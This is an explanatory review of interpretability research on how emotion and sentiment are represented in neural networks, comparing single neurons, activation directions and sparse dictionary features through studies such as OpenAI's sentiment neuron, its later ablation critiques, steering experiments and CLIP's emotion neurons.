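# Single emotion neurons and sparse dictionary features as units for reading emotion in neural networks

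## Neurons, directions and features: the candidate units

Researchers have tried to locate emotion concepts inside neural networks. Most readers of the sentence "John wants to be alone" would guess that John is sad, though no word in it names a feeling. A large language model (LLM), which continues a text one word or word-piece at a time, has to make the same inference to say how John feels. Everything it computes along the way is a list of numbers. A person might be able to read the sadness from one neuron, which is a single number in the list, from a direction, which is a weighted mix of many neurons, or from a dictionary feature. Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of items, with only a few active at a time.

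### Neurons and the residual stream

A neuron is one coordinate of a network's internal activity as the architecture defines it, such as one unit of a hidden layer. Its activation is the number it takes on a given input. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy layer in *Neuron Interpretation*. The neuron takes the previous layer's values, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and weights them by 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The layer then applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is about 0.67. Two more neurons with other weights have activations of 1.57 and 0.00, so the layer's activity on this input is (0.67, 1.57, 0.00). In convolutional networks, which process images, "neuron" usually means a filter that slides over the image and has a value at every position.

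Most LLMs are transformers, and the word "neuron" fits one part of a transformer badly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this part the residual stream. Each word-piece has its own stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. With only two coordinates, the stream might start at (0.5, 0.1). An attention layer, which moves information between word-pieces, adds (0.2, 0.4). An MLP layer, which contains hidden neurons like those above, then adds (−0.1, 0.3), so the stream becomes (0.6, 0.8). Real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of coordinates.

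Those coordinates have no special meaning, or in technical terms, the stream has no privileged basis. Suppose the stream is (0.6, 0.8) and a later layer weights it by 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If we rotate the coordinate system so that both the stream and the weights become (1, 0), the sum is still 1. Applying the same rotation to every matrix that touches the stream would leave the network's outputs unchanged on every input, even though the first coordinate would change from 0.6 to 1. A finding such as "coordinate 1 is high when John is sad" would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

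A nonlinearity such as the ReLU removes this freedom. Applied to (0.6, −0.8), the ReLU gives (0.6, 0). If the vector is first rotated to (1, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (0.6, −0.8). The results differ, so rotating the coordinates of such a layer changes what the network computes. The same is true of the cells of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence, because the network scales and squashes each cell separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates like these. It cautions that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron stands for but does not guarantee that the answer is one clean concept, because a network may store more concepts than it has neurons.

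The argument about the stream needs qualifying, because some stream coordinates do stand out in large trained transformers, with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained transformers with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned essentially as well as ordinary ones, and the heavy-tailed values disappeared from the stream. A tentative explanation is that Adam, the training routine, produces these values because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate's unusual size is therefore not by itself a reason to think it represents anything.

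### Directions have to be found

A layer has a finite number of neurons, but its activity space contains infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs a procedure for picking one. A common procedure is to subtract one average activity from another. If the toy layer's average activity is (0.9, 1.4, 0.1) on sad sentences and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on neutral ones, the difference, (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), is a candidate sadness direction. To read it on a new input, one multiplies the layer's activity by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products, an operation called projection. For the activity (0.67, 1.57, 0.00), this gives 0.40 + 1.26 = 1.66. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which one coordinate of the direction is 1 and the others are 0.

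In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had an LLM write 56 short first-person passages for each of four positive states, such as contentment and relief, and each of four negative ones, such as distress and dread. They ran the passages through each model under study, averaged the activity at a middle layer, and subtracted the negative mean from the positive. They then removed the ten main axes along which 96 neutral passages varied, so that ordinary variation between texts would not be mistaken for emotion. The resulting direction depends on these choices. A direction that contrasts all the good states with all the bad ones will hardly distinguish sadness from dread, and contrasting sad texts with neutral ones gives a different vector from contrasting them with the average over many emotions.

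A researcher can also find the weights by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activity, instead of subtracting averages. In the toy case, the probe might take the projection, subtract a threshold of 1.0, and convert the remaining 0.66 into a 66 per cent probability that the sentence is sad. By restricting a probe to one input, researchers can search for the single neuron that best predicts the label, and Feucht and Bau describe work that located neurons in LLMs this way. The architecture fixes where a neuron is, but finding out what it responds to still takes labelled data and a search.

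Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify a speaker's emotional state from 15 options, including states that the speaker hides. On held-out dialogues of the same kind, it identified hidden emotions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. On a large collection of natural documents, the passages that activated it most strongly contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

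### Ablation and steering

A unit may track sadness without affecting what the network does next. Researchers test for an effect by ablation, which means setting the unit to zero, or removing it, and measuring what the network or a classifier loses. Setting the second toy neuron to zero changes the activity to (0.67, 0.00, 0.00), which lowers the projection from 1.66 to 0.40 and the probe's probability from 66 to 35 per cent. Some of the signal survives in the neighbouring neuron. Ablating the direction removes all of it, because subtracting the projected part leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 0.00), which projects to exactly zero. In a real image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

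In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, a text in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by the words "John feels". They set each active dictionary feature to zero in turn and measured the effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". Of the two features with the largest effect, one responded elsewhere in the data to a need or desire to be alone, and the other to sadness. They also ranked the features by how strongly they fired, leaving aside those that respond to the start of any text. The desire-to-be-alone feature still came first, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone", and the sadness feature ranked lower.

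Most such features also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 per cent of a random sample of features, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in any earlier layer whose activation correlated with the feature's above 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

In steering, the researcher raises or lowers a unit or direction while the model runs and watches how the output changes. Adding twice the toy direction turns (0.67, 1.57, 0.00) into (1.87, 3.17, 0.00) and raises the projection from 1.66 to 3.66. Any large enough push disturbs a network, so a good experiment also pushes along random directions of the same length, as Berg and Kaiser did. It should stay below the strength at which the text becomes incoherent. Even then, steering shows only that a direction can change the output, not that it does so when nobody is steering. Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge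 at ten times its highest natural activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence of what the feature represents but poor evidence of its role in ordinary text, where its activation never gets that high.

### Four senses of "emotion in a model"

If a unit responds to John's sentence, a researcher could have found one of four things. The simplest is recognition, where the network detects that the text is about a sad person. The second is expression, where the output has an emotional tone, such as a chatbot's sorrowful reply. The third is an internal representation that influences behaviour, for instance by making the model more cautious or more agreeable, whether or not its words sound emotional. The fourth is felt experience, which is what most people mean when they say that John is sad.

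The emotion a model recognizes in a situation can differ from the one the speaker expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more, changing only the dose. The reading for "terrified" in the later layers was higher at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The reading reflected the situation, so a monitor that treated it as a measure of the user's mood would have been wrong.

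Berg and Kaiser tested whether steering can influence a model's choices without changing the text it reads. Each model first wrote, without steering, about visits to two places with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7". They then had the model process the same text again while steering it towards positive or negative valence during the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before asking it to choose between the zones. Although the visible text was identical in all conditions, the models leaned towards a zone paired with positive steering and away from one paired with negative steering. The effect was stronger at higher doses and was robust in five of the seven models.

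Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of an emotional human and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They say the term does not imply subjective experience. The Transmitter's essay on the work, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, compares this with the way people say a laptop stores and retrieves a picture from memory without concluding that it reminisces. The word "functional" is also open to dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) compare the claim with what emotions do in living creatures, where they reorganise attention, speed up decisions and prime action, which is more than any single representation of a concept does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear and assign it to a fictional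 character or to the user, in which case the fear is not the model's in any sense.

The experiments on neurons, directions and features concern the recognition, expression and influence of emotion. They don't show whether the networks feel anything. Berg and Kaiser, who are interested in AI welfare, leave it unclear whether any experience accompanies the effects they measured.

### Valence and arousal

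An emotion reading also needs a scale. Psychologists often place emotions on two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores both from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. John's sadness might score −0.6 for valence and −0.3 for arousal, while anger would have a similar valence but high arousal. The scheme comes from James Russell, who found in 1980 that emotions fall roughly in a circle around these axes. In his account, the two numbers describe "core affect", a continuous background state, and a particular emotion arises when a person attributes that state to a cause and names it.

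Both axes appear inside LLMs, valence more clearly than arousal. Sun and colleagues computed a direction for each of 27 emotions in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and searched among those directions for the two axes. The correlation with the model's own ratings of the emotion words was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In a harder test, against human ratings of 44,728 English words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because an isolated word indicates little about arousal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found correlations with human ratings of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports significant agreement with human valence and arousal scores in many layers of two open models, 36 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Reichman, Avsian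 and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, likewise describe emotion in LLMs as encoded in directions and distributed across layers.

This geometry is weaker evidence than it may seem. Sofroniew and colleagues call it unsurprising and expect a simple statistical model of word meanings to produce something similar, since human writing already arranges emotion words this way. Valence and arousal are also coarse measures. Alone, they would barely separate fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal, and that difference matters for many uses.

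The requirements for a unit depend on what the reading is for. A firm that sorts customer reviews into pleased and displeased needs a unit that agrees with human labels, whether or not the network uses that unit. Someone who wants to explain why a model answered as it did also needs ablation results. A safety team that watches a deployed model for signs of desperation, for example, also needs the unit to fire on cases nobody thought to include in the test set, and not to fire when those signs are absent. Neurons, directions and dictionary features therefore need to be compared on how reliable their readings are for each purpose.

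## The sentiment neuron in a review-trained LSTM

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained an LSTM to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 cells took positive values after favourable reviews and negative values after unfavourable ones. A firm could sort customer reviews fairly well by reading this neuron alone. "Sentiment" here means whether a text is for or against its subject, which is close to valence, so the neuron cannot separate an angry reviewer from a disappointed one. It is still the best-known case of an emotion-related concept concentrated in a single coordinate, and other researchers have examined it closely enough to show how much we can conclude from such a finding.

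### Training the network and finding the neuron

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn sentiment without labels. Earlier attempts had trained on novels, which have little in common with the consumer reviews used for testing, so they trained theirs on 82 million product reviews. These came to about 38 billion bytes (in English, a byte is nearly always one character). The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each possible input character has its own rule for updating the network's state. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. At each byte, the network gave a probability for every possible next byte, and training adjusted it only to improve those predictions.

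Each cell of an LSTM holds a number that the network updates at every byte. A forget gate, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep, and an input gate sets how much of a new candidate value to add. If the cell holds 0.60, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.8, the new value is 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) traces the sentiment neuron through a review character by character. Its value changes sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and also changes at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

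The researchers needed labelled reviews to find the neuron. They ran each review through the trained network, took the values of all 4,096 cells at the end, and squashed them to lie between −1 and 1. They then fitted a probe, a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of these values into a probability that the review is positive.

With thousands of weights and few labelled reviews, such a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the score being maximised during fitting. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Radford and colleagues used L1 because it worked better when labels were scarce.

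The L1 penalty also made the neuron easy to notice. Suppose cell A is +1 after good reviews and −1 after bad ones, and cell B follows the same pattern at half the strength. A classifier that must output 2 for good reviews can give A a weight of 2 and ignore B, or it can give A a weight of 1.6 and B a weight of 0.8, since 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. An L1 penalty favours using A alone, because the absolute weights then sum to 2 rather than 2.4. An L2 penalty favours using both cells, because the squared weights then sum to 3.2 rather than 4.

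Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the number of examples an L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. In simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input among up to 1,000, the L1 version's error stayed low, while the L2 version's error quickly approached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Ng also showed that rotating the coordinate system can change the L1 version's predictions but not the L2 version's. The L1 penalty therefore favours solutions that lie along single coordinates, which is reasonable in an LSTM because its cells form a privileged basis.

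According to OpenAI, the fitted classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units", and inspecting those units revealed the sentiment neuron. In the toy example, however, cell B got a weight of zero even though it tracks sentiment perfectly. Finding only a few nonzero weights is therefore good evidence that a strong unit exists, but it does little to show that the other units carry no information about sentiment.

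### How well one neuron predicts

On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the neuron's final values form two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold between them classified 92.30 per cent of test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 cells reached 92.88 per cent, so the other 4,095 cells added less than 0.6 percentage points. The neuron alone did better than a strong system trained on labelled reviews, which scored 91.87 per cent, but worse than the best system of the time, which scored 94.09 per cent.

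The better-known score of 91.8 per cent came from a classifier that used all the cells. The test was the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of single sentences from film reviews. The previous record was 90.2 per cent. The classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match one earlier system trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the record holder.

The network did less well on text that differed more from its training data. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, mostly of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Ten thousand times as much labelled data raised it by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22 per cent, just below the 95.64 per cent of a simple classifier that counts short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that a network trained on product reviews has learned little about hospitality or atmosphere, and that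 the final cell values mostly reflect the last few sentences of a long review. The network also did poorly on a test of whether two image captions have similar meanings.

A sentiment neuron also appeared in other training runs. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network, trained with nearly the same settings, whose best single cell scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018) repeated the approach with 8,192 cells and reached 93.8 per cent on SST using all of them. In some retrained networks the neuron takes negative values for praise, so anyone who builds a classifier on it has to check its sign first.

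Whether a sentiment unit forms depends heavily on the amount of training text. In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) found a sentiment unit after training on 20 million reviews but none after training on 0.2 million. Denk also looked for a unit that separates happy from sad song lyrics, a distinction closer to the everyday sense of emotion, and found none. However, the lyrics corpus had only 57,650 songs, and classifiers using all the cells also did badly, so this result is little evidence either way about whether a larger network would develop a mood neuron.

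Radford and colleagues call it an open question why sentiment ends up in one cell. They suspect the network learns sentiment because it is very useful for predicting the rest of a review. A reviewer who has just complained will probably choose different words from one who has just praised the product. They suggest that sentiment is concentrated in one cell because the gates act on each cell separately. A cell with its own forget gate can hold sentiment for hundreds of characters, whereas sentiment spread over many cells would need many gates to work together. They did not test either explanation experimentally. The gate explanation also would not extend to every concept, because a network with more concepts to store than neurons may have to let them overlap, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

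### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

The small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 per cent shows that the other cells add little to what the sentiment neuron already provides. It doesn't show that almost all of the network's information about sentiment is in this one neuron, as Radford and colleagues concluded. If another cell were an exact copy of the neuron, it would contain the same information, but adding it to the classifier wouldn't improve accuracy. Finding out what the other cells contain requires taking the sentiment neuron away.

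Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the original network's published weights. They removed the sentiment neuron from the inputs, trained a new classifier on the remaining 4,095 cells, and compared it with classifiers trained on all the cells and on the neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR) and Amazon customer reviews (CR).

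| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. On SST, deleting it raised accuracy by 0.11 points, which is two sentences in the standard test set of 1,821, so the safer reading is that the deletion made no difference there. Donnelly and Roegiest go too far when they read this gain as a sign that the neuron can hinder a classifier. Using the neuron alone lowered accuracy by about three points on each of the short-review collections and by less than one on IMDB, so the original comparison, on IMDB, happened to be the one most favorable to the neuron.

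They then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each, using SST. Most of these classifiers beat the one based on the sentiment neuron, which fell in the lower tail of their scores. A random set of 100 has only about a 2.4 per cent chance of including the sentiment neuron, so its presence cannot explain the result. They also deleted neurons starting with those weighted most heavily in the full classifier. Accuracy did not fall to the level of the sentiment neuron alone until about 100 neurons were left.

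These results refute the claim that the other neurons hold almost no information about sentiment, though the sentiment neuron could still be remarkable. A classifier needed about 100 ordinary neurons, each with a weight tuned to the labelled data, to match the sentiment neuron with a threshold. The network stores sentiment redundantly, strongly in one neuron and weakly in many others that a classifier can combine.

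Sentiment readings can be fragile despite this redundancy. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, and accuracy using all the final cell values fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16 per cent. A single word was often enough to change the classification of a short review. It barely affected accuracy on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but ten copies lowered accuracy to 50.30 per cent for "Wonderful" and 53.17 per cent for "Terrible".

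This test used the full set of cells, not the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron is probably vulnerable in the same way, since it behaves as a running estimate that each strong word can shift. Much of the weakness comes from reading the state only at the end. When the classifier used each cell's average over the whole review, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89 per cent with either word added. Without added words, however, averaging scored 88.03 per cent, nearly four points below using the final values.

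### Predictive, necessary, used and able to steer

The disagreement over the sentiment neuron becomes easier to settle once four properties are kept apart:

- A neuron is sufficient for prediction if a classifier that sees nothing else labels texts well.
- It is necessary for prediction if every classifier does badly without it.
- The language model itself needs the neuron if the model's own output gets worse when researchers disable the neuron during a run.
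- The neuron can steer the model if pushing its value up or down changes the output in the expected direction.

The threshold result on IMDB shows that the sentiment neuron is sufficient for predicting sentiment within reviews, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it is not necessary for prediction. Neither result shows whether the language model itself depends on the neuron. A classifier receives the network's 4,096 numbers only after the network has finished reading, with the sentiment neuron working normally at every byte, so deleting one of those numbers changes the classifier's inputs but not the network. The remaining cells may even get some of their information about sentiment from the neuron, because an LSTM feeds its state back into all the cells at each step.

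Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank causal questions on a ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as whether a unit's value predicts a label. The next is intervention, such as ablation or steering. The highest is counterfactuals, such as whether a particular review would have continued differently had the unit been lower. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. A unit that predicts sentiment might not affect the output, for example, if some earlier part of the network drives both.

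Sufficiency and necessity need separate tests, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes both. To test whether a unit is sufficient to restore a behaviour, researchers copy its normal value into a run with altered input and check whether the behaviour returns. To test whether the unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour, they copy its value from the altered run into a normal run and check whether the behaviour disappears. If a behaviour has two independent routes, each may be able to restore it alone, so neither is necessary.

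### Generating text with the neuron held fixed

Radford and colleagues intervened on the running network only to steer the text it generated. They held the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote reviews. At +1 it produced praise such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced mostly complaints about broken or ill-fitting products. Some of the reviews generated at −1 also contained praise, including one that opened with "Great little item." The researchers suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

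They printed ten samples and gave no score. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of fixing the sentiment neuron in a network of the same design. They took 1,000 real reviews each from Amazon and Yelp and generated 20 new reviews from each one, with and without the neuron fixed to match the original's sentiment. A separate classifier, about 96 per cent accurate on real reviews, then judged the sentiment of the generated reviews. On Amazon, fixing the neuron raised the share with the intended sentiment from 63.2 to 70.7 per cent. On Yelp, the share was 71.0 per cent without fixing the neuron and 70.1 per cent with it, a difference within the margin of error.

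An effect of seven or eight points on one site and none on the other is much weaker than the printed samples suggest. The design may understate the neuron's power, since the starting review already pushed the network towards the intended sentiment. Setting the neuron against the starting review would have been a harder test. Neither group reports fixing a randomly chosen neuron for comparison, which would also have made the test harder. The experiments fixed the neuron at +1 or −1, the limits of what such a cell can output, whereas its value keeps changing in ordinary reading. The results support the claim that later computation in the network responds to this neuron, but they don't show how much of the sentiment in an ordinary generated review comes through it.

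### Testing what the language model needs

Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether holding the neuron at zero made the network's predictions worse. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test for grammatical number in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", a language model has to retain the subject's plural number across a singular noun to predict "greet" rather than "greets". Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each of the 1,300 units of an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, one at a time, and measured how often the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability. Zeroing one unit cut accuracy on sentences of this type from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. Zeroing another cut accuracy for singular subjects from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent.

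In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", no single unit mattered. With both special units excluded, a classifier could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words after the subject, but it gave wrong answers once the second noun arrived. A researcher whose only test was a classifier on those early words would have called the two units dispensable, although the network needed them in harder sentences. The sentiment neuron could likewise be dispensable in a one-sentence review but essential for carrying a verdict across a long one. The published accuracy figures don't rule this out.

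A null result from zeroing the sentiment neuron would also need careful interpretation. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied a multilingual transformer that represents each word with 768 neurons. Zeroing the 50 neurons that differed most with the gender of Spanish words made only 1 per cent of the model's word predictions wrong. Shifting the same neurons towards their average for the other gender made 49 per cent of predictions wrong, and 37 per cent were the right word in the wrong gender. They also found that the small sets of neurons that worked best for a probe were not the ones with the most influence on the model's output. For the sentiment neuron, zero is roughly the midpoint between praise and complaint, so zeroing it would amount to marking the review as neutral. Replacing its value with one from a review of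 the opposite sentiment would be a stronger test.

Later researchers looked for sets of emotion neurons in transformers, but the corresponding test for sentiment in these models has used a direction in the residual stream. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, removed such a direction while the model classified SST sentences through its next-word predictions, with no added probe. The model lost 76 per cent of its accuracy above chance.

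## Emotion neurons in CLIP

Four years after the sentiment neuron, researchers at OpenAI found dozens of neurons in an image model that respond to more specific emotions and mental states, such as happiness, shock or sleepiness. The model, CLIP, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so that an image's numbers would be more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. CLIP can then sort images into new categories described in words, by picking the description whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

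In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side, mostly in a mid-sized version with 2,560 neurons in that layer. A ReLU follows this layer, so its neurons form a privileged basis. A multimodal neuron responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to the hero in costume, to comic-book drawings and to a picture of the word "spider", which the vision side has to read from the pixels.

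The researchers compare these neurons with neurons that neuroscientists reported in human patients in 2005. One of those responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Feucht and Bau are wary of the comparison. One of the neuroscientists now doubts that line of research, and CLIP could hardly match pictures to captions without some abstract representation of what the pictures are about. Goh and colleagues also prefer to describe the neurons more modestly, as a visual version of topic features. On this view, a happiness neuron detects that a picture has to do with happiness, whether or not it shows a happy person.

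### Finding out what a neuron detects

The researchers first looked at the images that activated each neuron most, and at the English words that activated it most when printed as pictures. They also used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to maximize the neuron's activation.

Feature visualization works poorly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the result either mixes them into nonsense or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards one theme, or facet, at a time. For the face facet, they trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to distinguish faces from ordinary photographs. They then maximised

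f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where x is the image, g(x) is the earlier layer's activity, f is the rest of the network up to the chosen neuron, and w holds the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how much each coordinate of the earlier layer affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate that indicates a face therefore adds much to the total only if it also affects the neuron. A simpler bonus, wᵀg(x), rewards any face at all, and it gave much worse pictures. For the emotion neurons, the face facet produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. Since the procedure asks for a face, only the expression is informative.

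All these checks use inputs that activate a neuron strongly, which are rare. To cover the full range of activations, the researchers divided it into equal bands, from most negative to most positive, and drew the same number of images from each. Filling the extreme bands meant checking millions of images. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then labelled more than 1,500 images for the plots of a few neurons, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. This kept him from reading the expected concept into images he knew to be strong activators. But he chose his categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, and one person's labels can't show how often two people would agree.

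### What the emotion neurons respond to

The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". The surprise neuron fires even when most of a face is hidden, and also responds to "OMG!" and "WTF". Other emotion neurons respond to body language, drawings and the expressions of animals. A "positivity" neuron responds to written thanks and congratulations in several European languages and to the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

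A few neurons are narrower, such as one for silly expressions that responds most to the "duckface" pout and to peace signs. Goh and colleagues define emotion broadly, and a stricter definition would shorten their list. For example, they include a "creative" neuron that responds to art studios, partly because some lists of emotions contain the word and partly because the neuron seems to help in captioning feelings.

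Some neurons mainly detect something other than emotion but also help represent an emotion. A neuron for jails and imprisonment helps represent "persecuted", one for pornography seems to help represent arousal, and one for question marks helps represent "curious". Someone who searched the layer for neurons whose top images show emotions would miss all three.

Goh and colleagues think these neurons form because a small change in someone's expression can change which caption suits a picture. Radford and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the sentiment neuron, that it helps predict the rest of a review. An early version of CLIP that was trained to predict captions instead of matching them to pictures had similar features, so the matching task doesn't seem essential.

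### The "mental illness" neuron

Goh and colleagues examined what they call the "mental illness" neuron more closely than any other emotion neuron. It responds to written words for negative states, such as "depression", "anxiety" and "lonely", to words about treatment, such as "therapy", and to insults such as "psycho". It responds more weakly to pictures of drugs, to faces that look sad or stressed, and to the names of negative emotions. The researchers treat it as an emotion neuron because its low and middle activations represent common feelings such as sadness, and people often use "depressed" for an ordinary bad mood.

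The strongest activations all came from images that Cammarata had labelled as related to mental illness or similar low-valence states. The most negative ones came from exercise, sport and music events, and many other images below zero were of pets or travel. The plot looks like a valence scale because it shows values from before the ReLU, which sets negative ones to zero. After the ReLU, a photograph of a football match and one of a blank wall could both have an activation of zero. The inhibition therefore helps researchers understand the neuron, but the rest of CLIP can't use it to tell a cheerful scene from a neutral one.

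What the neuron detects also depends on the threshold. A high threshold would select mostly pictures about mental illness, many of them containing text, while a lower one would also include sad faces. A poster advertising therapy would probably activate the neuron more than a photograph of someone in tears. The researchers found a sharper change in a neuron for East Africa, whose strongest activations came from flags and country names and whose medium ones came mostly from people's ethnicity. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones, so the images that activate a neuron most strongly can be a poor guide to what it usually responds to.

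Plots like these show a neuron's precision, the share of its firings in which the concept is present, but not its recall, the share of cases with the concept in which it fires. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million images show someone in distress. If a neuron fires strongly on 100 images, and 95 of these show distress, its precision is 95 per cent but its recall is only 9.5 per cent. Its activation is near zero on the other 905 distress images and on about 999,000 images without distress. If the plot samples 50 images from that band, it will probably include none of the 905, and the neuron will look like an excellent detector of distress despite its low recall.

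Estimating recall requires collecting images of a concept and measuring how often the neuron fires on them. Goh and colleagues did something like this for a Donald Trump neuron, using photographs of Trump and ten other public figures found through an image search. They warn that images gathered this way may not be representative. For the "mental illness" neuron they published only the first kind of plot, so its recall on pictures of sad or distressed people is unknown.

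### Emotion words as combinations of neurons

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP's vision side has emotion neurons, yet CLIP also recognises many of the less common emotions. To find out how, Goh and colleagues worked backwards from the score that CLIP computes for an image and a text. They approximated it as

score = (x_imgᵀ W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img holds the activations of the image neurons, x_text is the text's vector, W is a fixed matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The numerator is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the image when the text is fixed, and linear in the text when the image is fixed.

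For a fixed text, W x_text is a list of weights, one for each image neuron. For example, a model might have three image neurons, for smiles, tears and question marks, and represent the text "I feel happy" as the vector (1, 2). If the rows of W are (0.4, 0.2), (0.1, −0.3) and (0.1, 0.0), the weights are 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for smiles, 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for tears and 0.1 for question marks. An image with activations (2, 0, 1) then scores 1.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.7 before the division by the lengths, and an image with activations (0, 3, 0) scores −1.5. Goh and colleagues call such a list of weights an attribution. The list is also a direction in the image network's activity space, and CLIP computes it from a sentence, without labelled images.

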